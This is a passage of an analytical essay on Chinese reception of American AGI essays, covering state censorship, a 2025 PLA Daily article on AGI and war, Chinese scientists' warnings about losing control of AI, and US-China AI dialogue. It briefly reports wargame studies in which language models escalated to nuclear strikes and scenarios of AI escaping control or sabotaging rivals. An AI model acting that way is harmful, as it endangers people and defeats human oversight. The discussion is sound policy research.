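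An editor's choice is not always clearly separate from a state instruction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a system in which software scans for sensitive material and human censors make the final decision, especially on ambiguous cases. An editor who knows this has good reason to remove the party's name from a list of threats, even without an official's instruction, because software can find a name more easily than an argument. This would partly explain the pattern in the Wall Street News translation, but the software would probably also flag a passage about defending Taiwan.

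Duff's sample may also make censorship look milder than it was. Anyone who searches in 2026 for articles about an essay from June 2024 will find only those that are still online. If censors had deleted the most outspoken articles, the more cautious ones would remain, and their caution would look voluntary.

### A state-led narrative and a route to officials

The essays were freely accessible, widely covered and not systematically politicised, so Duff infers that China has "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI". His evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody had imposed a single line on Chinese commentary about these four essays. Among the sources on *AI 2027*, 60 percent mentioned a subject that the other 40 percent left out, which would be unlikely if someone had imposed one.

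Testing the wider claim would require a different sample, because Duff collected reactions to American essays and would have missed an official article about superintelligence that cited none of them. He also found that Chinese outlets consistently softened or omitted passages that present China as an adversary. A government has less need to issue a narrative when its editors already know what to avoid.

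Companies in China must register an AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its safety standards before they can legally launch it. China Media Project (2025) calls those standards "worlds away" from what people at Anthropic mean by AI safety. A commentator in China may write freely about losing control of superintelligence, even though the regulator checks chatbots for other things.

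Duff found only two state-affiliated outlets that discussed the essays. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Paper's item on *AI 2027* was a republished AI Era article, so it doesn't show what state journalists thought of the essay. Duff doesn't name the think tank, but its rank matters. An institute under a ministry could pass a paper on sabotage and deterrence to officials who deal with the United States, while a university centre with some state money might only be writing for other academics.

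Duff nevertheless thinks that tech commentators "may have significant influence over policymakers" and over important employees of Chinese AI companies. He relies on Matt Sheehan's account of how academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into Chinese regulation. That account makes such influence plausible, but Duff's data do not show it. They include no survey of officials and no official document that cites one of the 61 sources. Scholars who advise the government can also read Amodei in English instead of relying on AI Era.

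He also suggests that Chinese developers who have read about losing control of AI are less likely to build dangerous systems without knowing the risk, and that Western participants in official or unofficial talks with China can spend less time explaining basic concepts to counterparts who know about technology. Both suggestions are reasonable, but he counted articles and did not ask developers or negotiators what they had read, so Western experts at such talks would still do well to check what their counterparts know.

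If the commentators do reach officials, their editing affects what the officials learn. A minister who relied on AI Era's article about *AI 2027* would get the timeline forecast but not the race narrative, which an uncut translation sent through internal channels would include.

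## A 2025 essay on AGI and war in the Chinese army's newspaper

On January 21, 2025, PLA Daily, the Chinese army's official newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong and Hu warn that AGI could make war more likely and that people may be unable to control it. They also want the army to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. The essay cites none of the American essays in Duff's study. In 2026 a translator posted an AI-assisted, hand-edited English version on LessWrong.

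### The authors and the page

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the PLA's National Defence University, which trains the army's most senior commanders and answers directly to the party's Central Military Commission. Hu is a professor who held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed an order honouring him. Hu was writing about AlphaGo and military AI in 2016, so his interest in the subject predates the recent American essays.

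The essay ran on page 7, the newspaper's "Military Forum", in a long-running column on "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for AI-based warfare. Xinhua and Guangming Daily reposted it. The page allows disagreement. In May 2020, for example, one of its headings was "Contending views".

### "AGI" in English letters

The newspaper gives the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* once, followed by "AGI", and then uses only the English letters in the body of the essay. The translator takes this to mean that Rong and Hu are writing about artificial general intelligence, not general-purpose AI. The letters alone are weak evidence, since Chinese guides to making simple AI products use them too. But an editor's note above the essay defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, which makes the meaning clearer than any Five-Year Plan has.

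However, Rong and Hu do not keep to the definition. They call large language models "a representative form of AGI", although such models already existed and they do not claim that these models equal humans. They also use current military applications of AI to show what AGI can do. Because they use "AGI" sometimes for a future machine and sometimes for a chatbot, counting how often the term appears would overstate how much they say about human-level AI.

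### From a better weapon to a first strike

Rong and Hu begin by disputing the common view that large models are only an "enabling" technology, which improves existing weapons but will not transform war. Its supporters compare AI to cyberweapons, from which many countries once expected too much. The word for "enabling", *funeng*, comes from Chinese economic policy and later appeared in the AI+ plan. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would react faster and know more than any person and, more importantly, would speed up scientific progress. It would also control swarms of autonomous weapons that are effective in attack and hard to defend against. Their position differs greatly from the view that Kyle Chan attributes to Chinese officials, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

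Rong and Hu then consider whether AGI could make war disappear. The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed wars to mistaken judgements of each side's strength or will, and some scholars expect AGI to make wars rarer by correcting those mistakes. Rong and Hu object that not all wars start with a miscalculation. They add that AGI would create new uncertainties, because it is opaque and nobody has experience of using it in war. A commander with very good predictions might also become overconfident and gamble.

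Their strongest objection is that if AGI gives the attacker an advantage, a country's best defence is to strike first. Its opponent can reason the same way, so both become less safe and war becomes more likely.

Rong and Hu's view differs somewhat from the race narrative, because they think the advantage goes to whoever attacks first rather than whoever builds AGI first. A country could have that advantage even if its enemy had built AGI at the same time. They do expect an arms race, but their example is small and medium-sized countries buying drones. They fear that AGI will make weapons cheap and that countries will use immature ones in battle.

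They also think AGI makes a poor deterrent. The weapons lose much of their power to deter unless a government lets AGI decide when to fire, which would mean machines decide whether people live or die. Enemies would also find it hard to judge an AGI's real capabilities and could easily overestimate them.

Rong and Hu ask whether people could control an AGI that had surpassed them, but do not answer. Later they conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. One reason they give is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion. The translator finds this strange, since it is a reason not to trust humans.

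Much of the rest is philosophical. Rong and Hu argue that a war between machines is still a war, because one side still forces the other to submit. They doubt that a language model could rewrite the theory of war, since it has no practical experience of fighting. They end by advising readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and to focus first on working with it and guarding against an enemy's AGI *tuxi*. *Tuxi* means a sudden military attack, so this is not a warning that the United States might unexpectedly build AGI before China does.

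### Where the ideas came from

Several of the essay's ideas come from well-known Western authors. Rong and Hu cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They also borrow an argument from Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, that an AI with a command of language could change human culture and could get people to pull the trigger without needing to send killer robots. They apply Harari's argument to deepfakes and falsified drone footage in wartime. They do not say where either man made these claims.

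Rong and Hu report that in wargames at "Cornell University" large models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even when playing a neutral country. The researchers were actually from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern University and a wargaming centre at the Hoover Institution. They had posted their paper on arXiv, a preprint server hosted by Cornell, and press reports often shortened this to "Cornell University". According to the translator, the finding itself is accurate. All five models in the study tended to escalate, and some used nuclear weapons from a neutral position.

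The mistake suggests that Rong and Hu relied on a news report, in English or Chinese, since anyone who had opened the paper would probably have seen where its authors worked. Morris and Gao (2025) then repeated the error in the United States, attributing the study to Cornell when they summarised the essay for English readers in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

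Morris and Gao link the essay to OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which they say led Chinese military analysts to discuss AGI and deterrence more intensively. But Rong and Hu mention neither o3 nor OpenAI. The newsletter's other example is an article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in the first 2025 issue of an academic journal, and they probably wrote much of it before the announcement. Zhang and Du are more hopeful that AI can strengthen deterrence, and they borrow from Western deterrence specialists such as Alex Wilner, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams. Western ideas about AI therefore also reach Chinese military authors through scholarship on deterrence, which doesn't depend on forecasts of AGI.

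### No date and no Manhattan Project

Rong and Hu give no date for AGI. They do not mention Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published seven months before their essay, or the US congressional commission's proposal, made two months before the essay, for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They also do not name the United States, although most of the military articles in Jinghan Zeng's study do.

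An afterword by Ye Chaoyang comes closest to giving a timeline, and it suggests a long wait. He writes that whenever people think they have covered 90 percent of the distance to general AI, they may find they have barely passed 10 percent. He also quotes the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's short-term benefits and underestimate its long-term effects. He nonetheless concludes from this that whoever sees the technology's potential clearly will be better placed to win.

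Rong and Hu may have read Aschenbrenner and chosen not to cite him. A short newspaper essay has few references, and an officer may prefer to quote a famous scientist than an American who wants to defeat China. But the essay's traceable borrowings come from the wider Western debate about AI risk, and none is a timeline forecast or a race narrative.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, another American essay, also describes how fear of a rival's AI could lead a state to attack. The resemblance is a coincidence, as Rong and Hu published their essay more than a month before the American one.

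The first-strike argument had already appeared on the same forum page in May 2020, when PLA Daily (2020) warned that AI would shorten the time for decisions and make countries more inclined to strike first. The article called the AI arms race a "prisoner's dilemma" because no great power would dare to fall behind its rival, even if the technology was unreliable. It contained much of the race narrative, though not AGI, four years before *Situational Awareness*. Civilian scholars make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) blames American military AI for raising the risk of a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

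### How unusual the essay is

The most recent large review of Chinese military writing on AI found little like this essay. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American research institute, covers more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in news media and 16 journals with links to the PLA. Most of the articles are about how AI could speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The next most common subject is logistics, including warehouses, deliveries and equipment maintenance. The Chinese writers worry about scarce data, officers who don't understand AI, and enemies who might deceive Chinese systems or attack their computing centres.

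Wang and colleagues found little attention to uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation, both of which Rong and Hu discuss at length. They suggest that army researchers may not be interested in these risks, may discuss them only in internal journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. The choice of sources also explains part of the difference. Many of the 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and are unlikely to publish an essay on Plato and the nature of war. The review did include PLA Daily, and it cites an article from the same column dated two days after Rong and Hu's essay, but it doesn't cite the essay itself.

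Most of Rong and Hu's warnings were already familiar in PLA Daily. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023 and found that 132 of them, more than a third, dealt with military AI. The dangers they described included weapons that escape human control, unintended first strikes, and crises that move too fast for political leaders. Rong and Hu's doubts about controlling an AI more intelligent than people were less familiar. Takagi found that the 2023 articles assumed AI would approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a distant "singularity", and that humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

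Older reviews also describe an army occupied with practical problems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* uses 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to identify what Chinese defence experts saw as the main obstacles to developing and using military AI. An earlier CSET study recommended reading what officers and defence engineers write, because high-level plans are a poor guide to practice. By that standard, 100 articles on kill chains are better evidence of the army's priorities than one essay on AGI.

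The translator found no visible follow-up to the essay. In 2025 and 2026 military authors wrote instead about procurement, the use of DeepSeek's models and the integration of AI into command systems. This is one reader's judgement of a very large literature, but it is consistent with the RAND review, which covers the six months after the essay appeared, and with a PLA Daily commentary of April 2026. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that the newspaper called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the army to adopt AI faster, citing the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The war gave the newspaper a better argument for speed than any forecast of AGI, because AI had already been useful in it.

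### What American readers can take from it

American specialists disagree about how much authority such articles have. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) calls the writings of Chinese military theorists "not authoritative" but useful for spotting themes. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute thought that a September 2025 PLA Daily article on air warfare had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The Washington Times (2026) went further and presented that article as an "internal Chinese military report", although PLA Daily is sold to the public.

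Rong and Hu's essay deserves more weight than a blog post but much less than a military plan. PLA Daily's editors check articles against party and military positions, so they evidently found a warning that AGI might escape human control acceptable. Hu's rank and honours make it likely that other officers took him seriously. But the translator goes too far in citing the essay to suggest that China's "uppermost echelons" are thinking strategically about AGI. Two authors at a university wrote it, and it does not propose an AGI programme, a budget or a change in doctrine.

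Its effect in the United States was also small. Apart from the notice in *PLA Watch*, the essay attracted almost no attention for a year. The first partial translation, published on a specialist blog in January 2026, contained errors. Americans looking for proof of a Chinese AGI threat could have quoted the line about a surprise attack, but few in Washington seem to have known about it.

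## Scholars, government advisers and company founders

Rong and Hu took their worry about losing control of AI from Geoffrey Hinton, not from an American forecast of AGI. Civilian experts in China have been similarly selective. American essays on superintelligence tend to claim that AGI is coming soon, that it could escape human control, and that whoever gets it first wins. Several prominent Chinese scientists and government advisers agree that it could escape human control, but they rarely give a date for AGI, and some openly reject the idea of a race. Company founders talk about AGI more freely, but many expect to copy whatever the Americans invent.

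### How a foreign idea gets into a Chinese rule

Duff relied on Matt Sheehan's account of how foreign ideas reach Chinese regulators, but that account is based on rules that have little to do with AGI. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) examined the country's first two binding sets of rules on AI, one on algorithms that recommend content online and the other on deepfakes. He traced their terms and requirements back to the people who first raised them.

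Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create a need for a rule, and party ideology and Xi Jinping's worldview limit the acceptable answers. Academics, journalists and company researchers then argue over proposals in the "world of ideas", and ministries and party bodies write the final text. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found that Xi sets the general direction but does not appear to write specific AI rules.

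In 2020, a Chinese magazine described how food delivery apps' algorithms endangered couriers. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Technology companies persuaded the regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis". Chinese participants in these debates also studied foreign cases, including New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms and a deepfake video by BuzzFeed News.

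In both cases, however, the government already had its own reason to act. Officials wanted control over online content, and the popular news app Toutiao had let an algorithm choose which stories people saw. Foreign ideas helped fill in rules that Beijing wanted anyway. This may explain why the warning about losing control of AI has done better in China than the other two claims. Party leaders had for years called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", so an adviser worried about runaway AI could use words his superiors already approved of, although the leaders seem to have meant national security and state control.

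The account is less useful for understanding a decision to race for AGI. The internet regulator led the drafting of both sets of rules, but a national AGI programme would involve other ministries, a large budget and probably the army. Academics who can add a clause on couriers' working hours may have no say in such a programme.

### Loss of control

In 2021 Gao Wen and his co-authors warned in a paper on "strong AI" that an AGI able to improve itself could cause an "intelligence explosion". Without adequate countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, so the term shows borrowing, but from an old Western argument rather than the recent American essays. Sheehan thinks the paper mattered because of Gao's standing as the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session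 on AI. That session took place in 2018, before the paper, so it does not show that the Politburo heard the warning.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, more senior figures spoke up. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had been raising such concerns since about 2020. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan co-authored a paper with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Xue also chaired the science ministry's expert committee, whose 2021 document said AI must always remain under human control.

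In Sheehan's evidence, Xue's two roles are the clearest link between international warnings and Chinese policy texts. But the committee's document came two years before the paper, so Xue may have brought the idea to his foreign co-authors rather than taken it from them.

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "redlines" that AI developers should not cross. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed them, and in May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join a set of international safety commitments. In July the party leadership called for oversight of AI safety. It placed this call in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief, food, medicines and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes from this that the leaders had large-scale dangers in mind, not censorship. Official commentaries were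 less consistent, with one mentioning jobs, privacy and international relations and an article in People's Daily calling for research into "frontier safety technology".

Sheehan wrote in 2024 that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger sign of concern. A partial counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper described it as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between countries without a treaty. The organisation's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a "research network", which is more modest than a government institute.

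In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is meant to guide technical standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing open models. Scientists had earlier raised such concerns in joint statements.

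AI safety had made less progress inside companies. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) gave differing impressions after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Graylin heard that regulators still understood "safety" mainly as control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from AI labs' priorities. Paul Triolo saw a safety community that had matured quickly. They differed partly because Triolo concentrated on research institutes, while Graylin concentrated on companies and contacts close to the regulators. Triolo's best example, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the skills to test advanced models, but he found little public evidence that it can make a company such as Alibaba hand over a model before release.

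Scientists do not run China's AI diplomacy. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at talks with the United States in Geneva in 2024.

### What Zeng Yi told Sanders

Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, accepts the warning about losing control of AI as fully as any Chinese expert. He and Xue joined Senator Bernie Sanders's panel by video on April 29, 2026. The newsletter Pekingnology transcribed the discussion in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng defended a call to stop the development of superintelligence, saying that nobody had "scientific evidence and a practical way" to keep it safe and that people might not notice in time when they needed to intervene.

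Some of his reasons would be familiar to an American audience. He cited the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that a provably 100 percent safe AI may be impossible. Their theorems do not fully support this, because they rule out only a general method for checking every possible program. Engineers can still prove some properties of a particular program.

Zeng called AI a "mirror" of human society. He said his institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, so making AI more like people would not make it safe. He hopes instead for a "super altruistic" AI that lives alongside humans and other animals, and he wants people to become kinder as well. He drew on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that knowledge and action are one. David Krueger, another panellist, was more pessimistic, and Zeng politely disagreed with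 him.

Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, had made a similar objection in January. He said that humans are greedy and deceptive, and asked whether machines should align with them. Both men accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but question the common Western proposal to give it human values.

It is hard to say how many Chinese experts agree with them. Zeng and Xue were the two Chinese experts Sanders chose to invite. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more warnings of this kind, but MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it was looking for hopeful signs.

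### A date for AGI

Gao Wen fears AGI but does not expect it soon. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he described it as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted researchers to urgently shift their efforts towards safety. Neither Zeng nor Xue gave Sanders a date for AGI.

Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank with close ties to the government, thinks nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, published on the website China-US Focus, Lu (2026) says the United States follows a "model-centric path" that treats AGI as the final goal and concentrates money and computing power in a few companies. He says this could bring breakthroughs quickly but might commit the country to the wrong technology. He says China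 follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path" that spreads AI through the economy and leaves room for several technical approaches, although coordination is expensive and breakthroughs are hard to schedule.

The evidence does not fully support the comparison. Lu claims that the United States began laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016 with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, but that White House report stated that general AI was at least decades away. Lu finds an AGI strategy in an earlier American document, much as Matthew Johnson finds one in Xi's 2018 speech.

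Lu also writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Three months earlier, the Five-Year Plan had called for exploring paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Lu may read the phrase as "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI, or he may have overlooked it. Either way, a Chinese specialist writing about AGI strategy did not treat the line as important, while some American readers took it for a declaration.

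Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, noted at Davos in January 2026 that the AI+ plan never mentions AGI, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He added that the government understands the importance of AGI but has chosen to emphasise adoption. His account is close to Helen Toner's reading of the Politburo's April 2025 session.

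Founders have been bolder than the scholars. "Our destination is AGI," Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in a speech in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. Statements like Wu's resemble the American essays more than anything in the scholars' writing does. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has good reason to tell customers that they will need much more of it.

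Chinese founders do not always mean by "AGI" what American readers imagine. Graylin found in 2026 that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, which he contrasts with the idea of a conscious or godlike machine. The contrast is too strong, because OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work. Chinese and American founders can use nearly the same definition and still disagree about what will happen after someone builds AGI.

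### Whether the first to arrive wins

At the Sanders event, Xue Lan said he wanted to change "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". He said most leading companies were American or Chinese for the moment, but a disruptive invention could change that, as it had in other industries. He described a global contest among companies to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

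As a Chinese government adviser addressing an American audience, Xue had an obvious interest in making China look unthreatening, but his proposals were specific. He suggested "safe zones" where the two countries could work together. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists common safety standards and shared monitoring of risks among these zones. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took the opposite view of the event, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

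Founders and researchers spoke to a Chinese audience at AGI-Next, a meeting that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on January 10, 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of a published transcript. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese.

| Speaker | Answer | Main reason |
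|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" | China can quickly copy whatever others discover, and often improves on it |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20 percent, which he called very optimistic | American companies may have 10 to 100 times as much computing power |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Optimistic, especially about consumer products | The internet also began in the United States, and China caught up |
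| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No number | China lags in research, but younger scientists take more risks |

Li did not ask what would happen if an American company reached AGI first, and nobody in the translated discussion addressed it. Kyle Chan has observed that Chinese participants in the AGI debate often expect to catch up even then. None of the answers to Li went that far, but this expectation is a natural extension of Yao Shunyu's answer. If Chinese engineers can reproduce a new method within months of seeing that it works, they might reproduce AGI in the same way.

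The belief that a country can catch up within months undermines the idea that the winner takes all. A government that expects to have the same technology six months after its rival has no reason to risk a war or skip safety tests to be first, and it can let the rival pay for the failed experiments. Kristy Loke, who also contributed to the Shanghai report, sees a similar assumption in the Chinese government's support for open models.

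American authors who believe in a decisive advantage reply that copying quickly may not help a follower much. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's AI does the research that produces the next AI. If it makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of work at the old pace. The follower will speed up too once it has the same AI, but by then the leader may have used its advantage to sabotage the follower or build weapons.

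The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly AI can improve itself, which two of the speakers addressed. Yao Shunyu said self-improvement had already begun, since Anthropic's Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project, but he saw it "more as a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Lin thought that even ChatGPT had looked like steady progress to the people building such models. If they are right, a follower has time to catch up, but neither offered a measurement that would settle the question.

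The speakers also gave reasons why catching up might be hard. Lin said that American labs use much of their computing power to research the next generation of models, while Chinese companies use most of theirs to serve customers. Tang warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because the best American models are closed and Chinese success with open ones can be misleading. Yao Shunyu was optimistic, but even he named OpenAI when Li asked who would probably discover the next major method. Copying also becomes harder if American companies stop selling their best models or describing how they work.

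Chinese policy advisers can reject the idea of an AI race with a final winner and still want China to move fast. They often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Their reason is the same as that of the army authors in Jinghan Zeng's study, who feared backwardness more than they hoped to lead.

### Where the founders learned to talk about AGI

Some of the founders' vocabulary comes from American labs. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, recalled giving talks in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023 with an opening slide about "ASI", or artificial superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had not yet published *Situational Awareness*, so Yao did not learn the term from that essay.

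Tang's history suggests that his interest in large models came from shared science. In 2019 his laboratory at Tsinghua put aside its successful work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, and moved to large models. He founded Zhipu that year, three years before ChatGPT and five before *Situational Awareness*, to see whether machines could think even a little like humans. American researchers had already published the main techniques, and anyone who could read the papers could see what larger models might do.

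In Afra Wang's interview *Topology of "China AI"*, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, called H, said that after ChatGPT appeared he deleted the Chinese question-and-answer app Zhihu and spent countless hours on LessWrong, a forum where many American arguments about AGI developed. H adopted the forum's vocabulary but not its expectations. He said that a company 18 months behind could still catch up, and cited the claim "We have no moat" from a leaked Google memo.

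H could think of only one person in the Chinese industry who truly believed in AGI, Liang Wenfeng. Wang suspected that many other founders use the term for prestige and government subsidies. According to H, Liang's belief rests on his technical view that AGI must be "sparse", with only a small part of the system working on any given problem, as in the human brain. DeepSeek's models use one such method, mixture of experts, which dates to a 1991 paper that Hinton co-wrote. H is one engineer describing a man who rarely gives interviews, and he may have overlooked other people in the industry who believe in AGI.

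The speakers at AGI-Next talked about memory, computing power and how models might keep learning after training, all subjects in the technical literature they share with American researchers. A founder who had learned about AGI mainly from the American essays would probably have talked about dates and decisive advantages. The setting may also have influenced what the speakers said, since geopolitics is an awkward subject on a public stage in Beijing. When asked for the odds of a Chinese company leading the world, Lin began by calling it "a dangerous question", because nobody at such an event is supposed to sound discouraging about the idea.

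## What Chinese leaders and state media said about the race, 2025 to 2026

Chinese leaders talk about competition with the United States more readily than the founders at AGI-Next did. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries compete but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should play to its strengths instead of guarding against the other. *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (Li Yan, 2026), an article about AI, quotes the remark. Most of the main Chinese statements of 2025 and 2026 accept a contest of this kind, but none is known to treat AGI as its end point or to give a date for AGI.

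### From Ding Xuexiang to the Five-Year Plan

In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, rejected unrestrained international competition in AI. "Unrestrained" still allows competition within limits, so he did not promise that China would stop trying to catch up. He also did not endorse a race to AGI or a timeline for it.

Gao Wen came closer to the idea of an AI race in a February 2025 People's Daily article, where he called AI a commanding height in great-power competition. But he gave no date for the move to strong AI, and a signed article does not commit the party to his views.

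The March 2026 Five-Year Plan carries far more authority, and its language is more combative. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and notes military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". The July 2025 American AI Action Plan, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", is no milder.

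ChatGPT's release between the two Chinese plans probably explains much of the increase in mentions. Paul Triolo points out that Washington's sweeping chip controls also came after the earlier plan. The controls gave Chinese planners another reason to sound tougher.

The five-year plan accepts the rivalry, but its one line on exploring paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence, or AGI) gives no date. Johanna Costigan notes that the government's annual work report, released the same month, does not mention AGI. She infers that Beijing sees AGI as a long-term goal, important enough to include in a five-year plan but not in a one-year report.

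### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. Five specialists analysed the speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, counts it among his most significant public statements on AI, because outsiders had previously seen only summaries of what he told the Politburo.

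Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, although he had raised it in January for future technologies in general. The older official word "controllable" is easier to read as a call for censorship or domestic technology than "loss of control" is. Graylin and colleagues quote a leading AI safety researcher at the conference who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

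Arcesati is more cautious, because an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control broadly enough to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Xi may therefore have been worried about people depending too much on AI as well as about AI escaping human control.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas leaders usually mention it briefly at the end. Lu attributes this to Chinese models now being close to the best in the world. When they lagged, officials could regard the dangers of the most advanced models as distant. On this view, the warning became relevant more because of Chinese companies' progress than because of any American essay.

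Kendra Schaefer also saw competition in the speech, mainly for influence abroad. Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which could make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. He also promoted the new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. China could win a contest for users and influence over rules without building AGI first.

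None of the five specialists reports that Xi gave a date for AGI in the speech or claimed that the first country to build it will dominate the others.

### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Explaining the decision, the Chinese foreign ministry called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue under different names.

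The American version comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in a list that the state broadcaster CCTV published as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | *Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua* (中美人工智能对话), "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
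| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout, with no mention of a new term |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Serious incidents | A channel for communication | A channel for communication |

China and the United States agreed on nearly everything except what to call the subject. The American fact sheet used a new term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence", although it appeared several hours later and Xinhua had time to see the new term.

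Trump claimed on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, but the statement it quotes is more reserved, saying that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American wording. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* makes the same distinction. China could respect the wording without adopting it, and the ministry added only that all parties could discuss the matter further as the technology develops.

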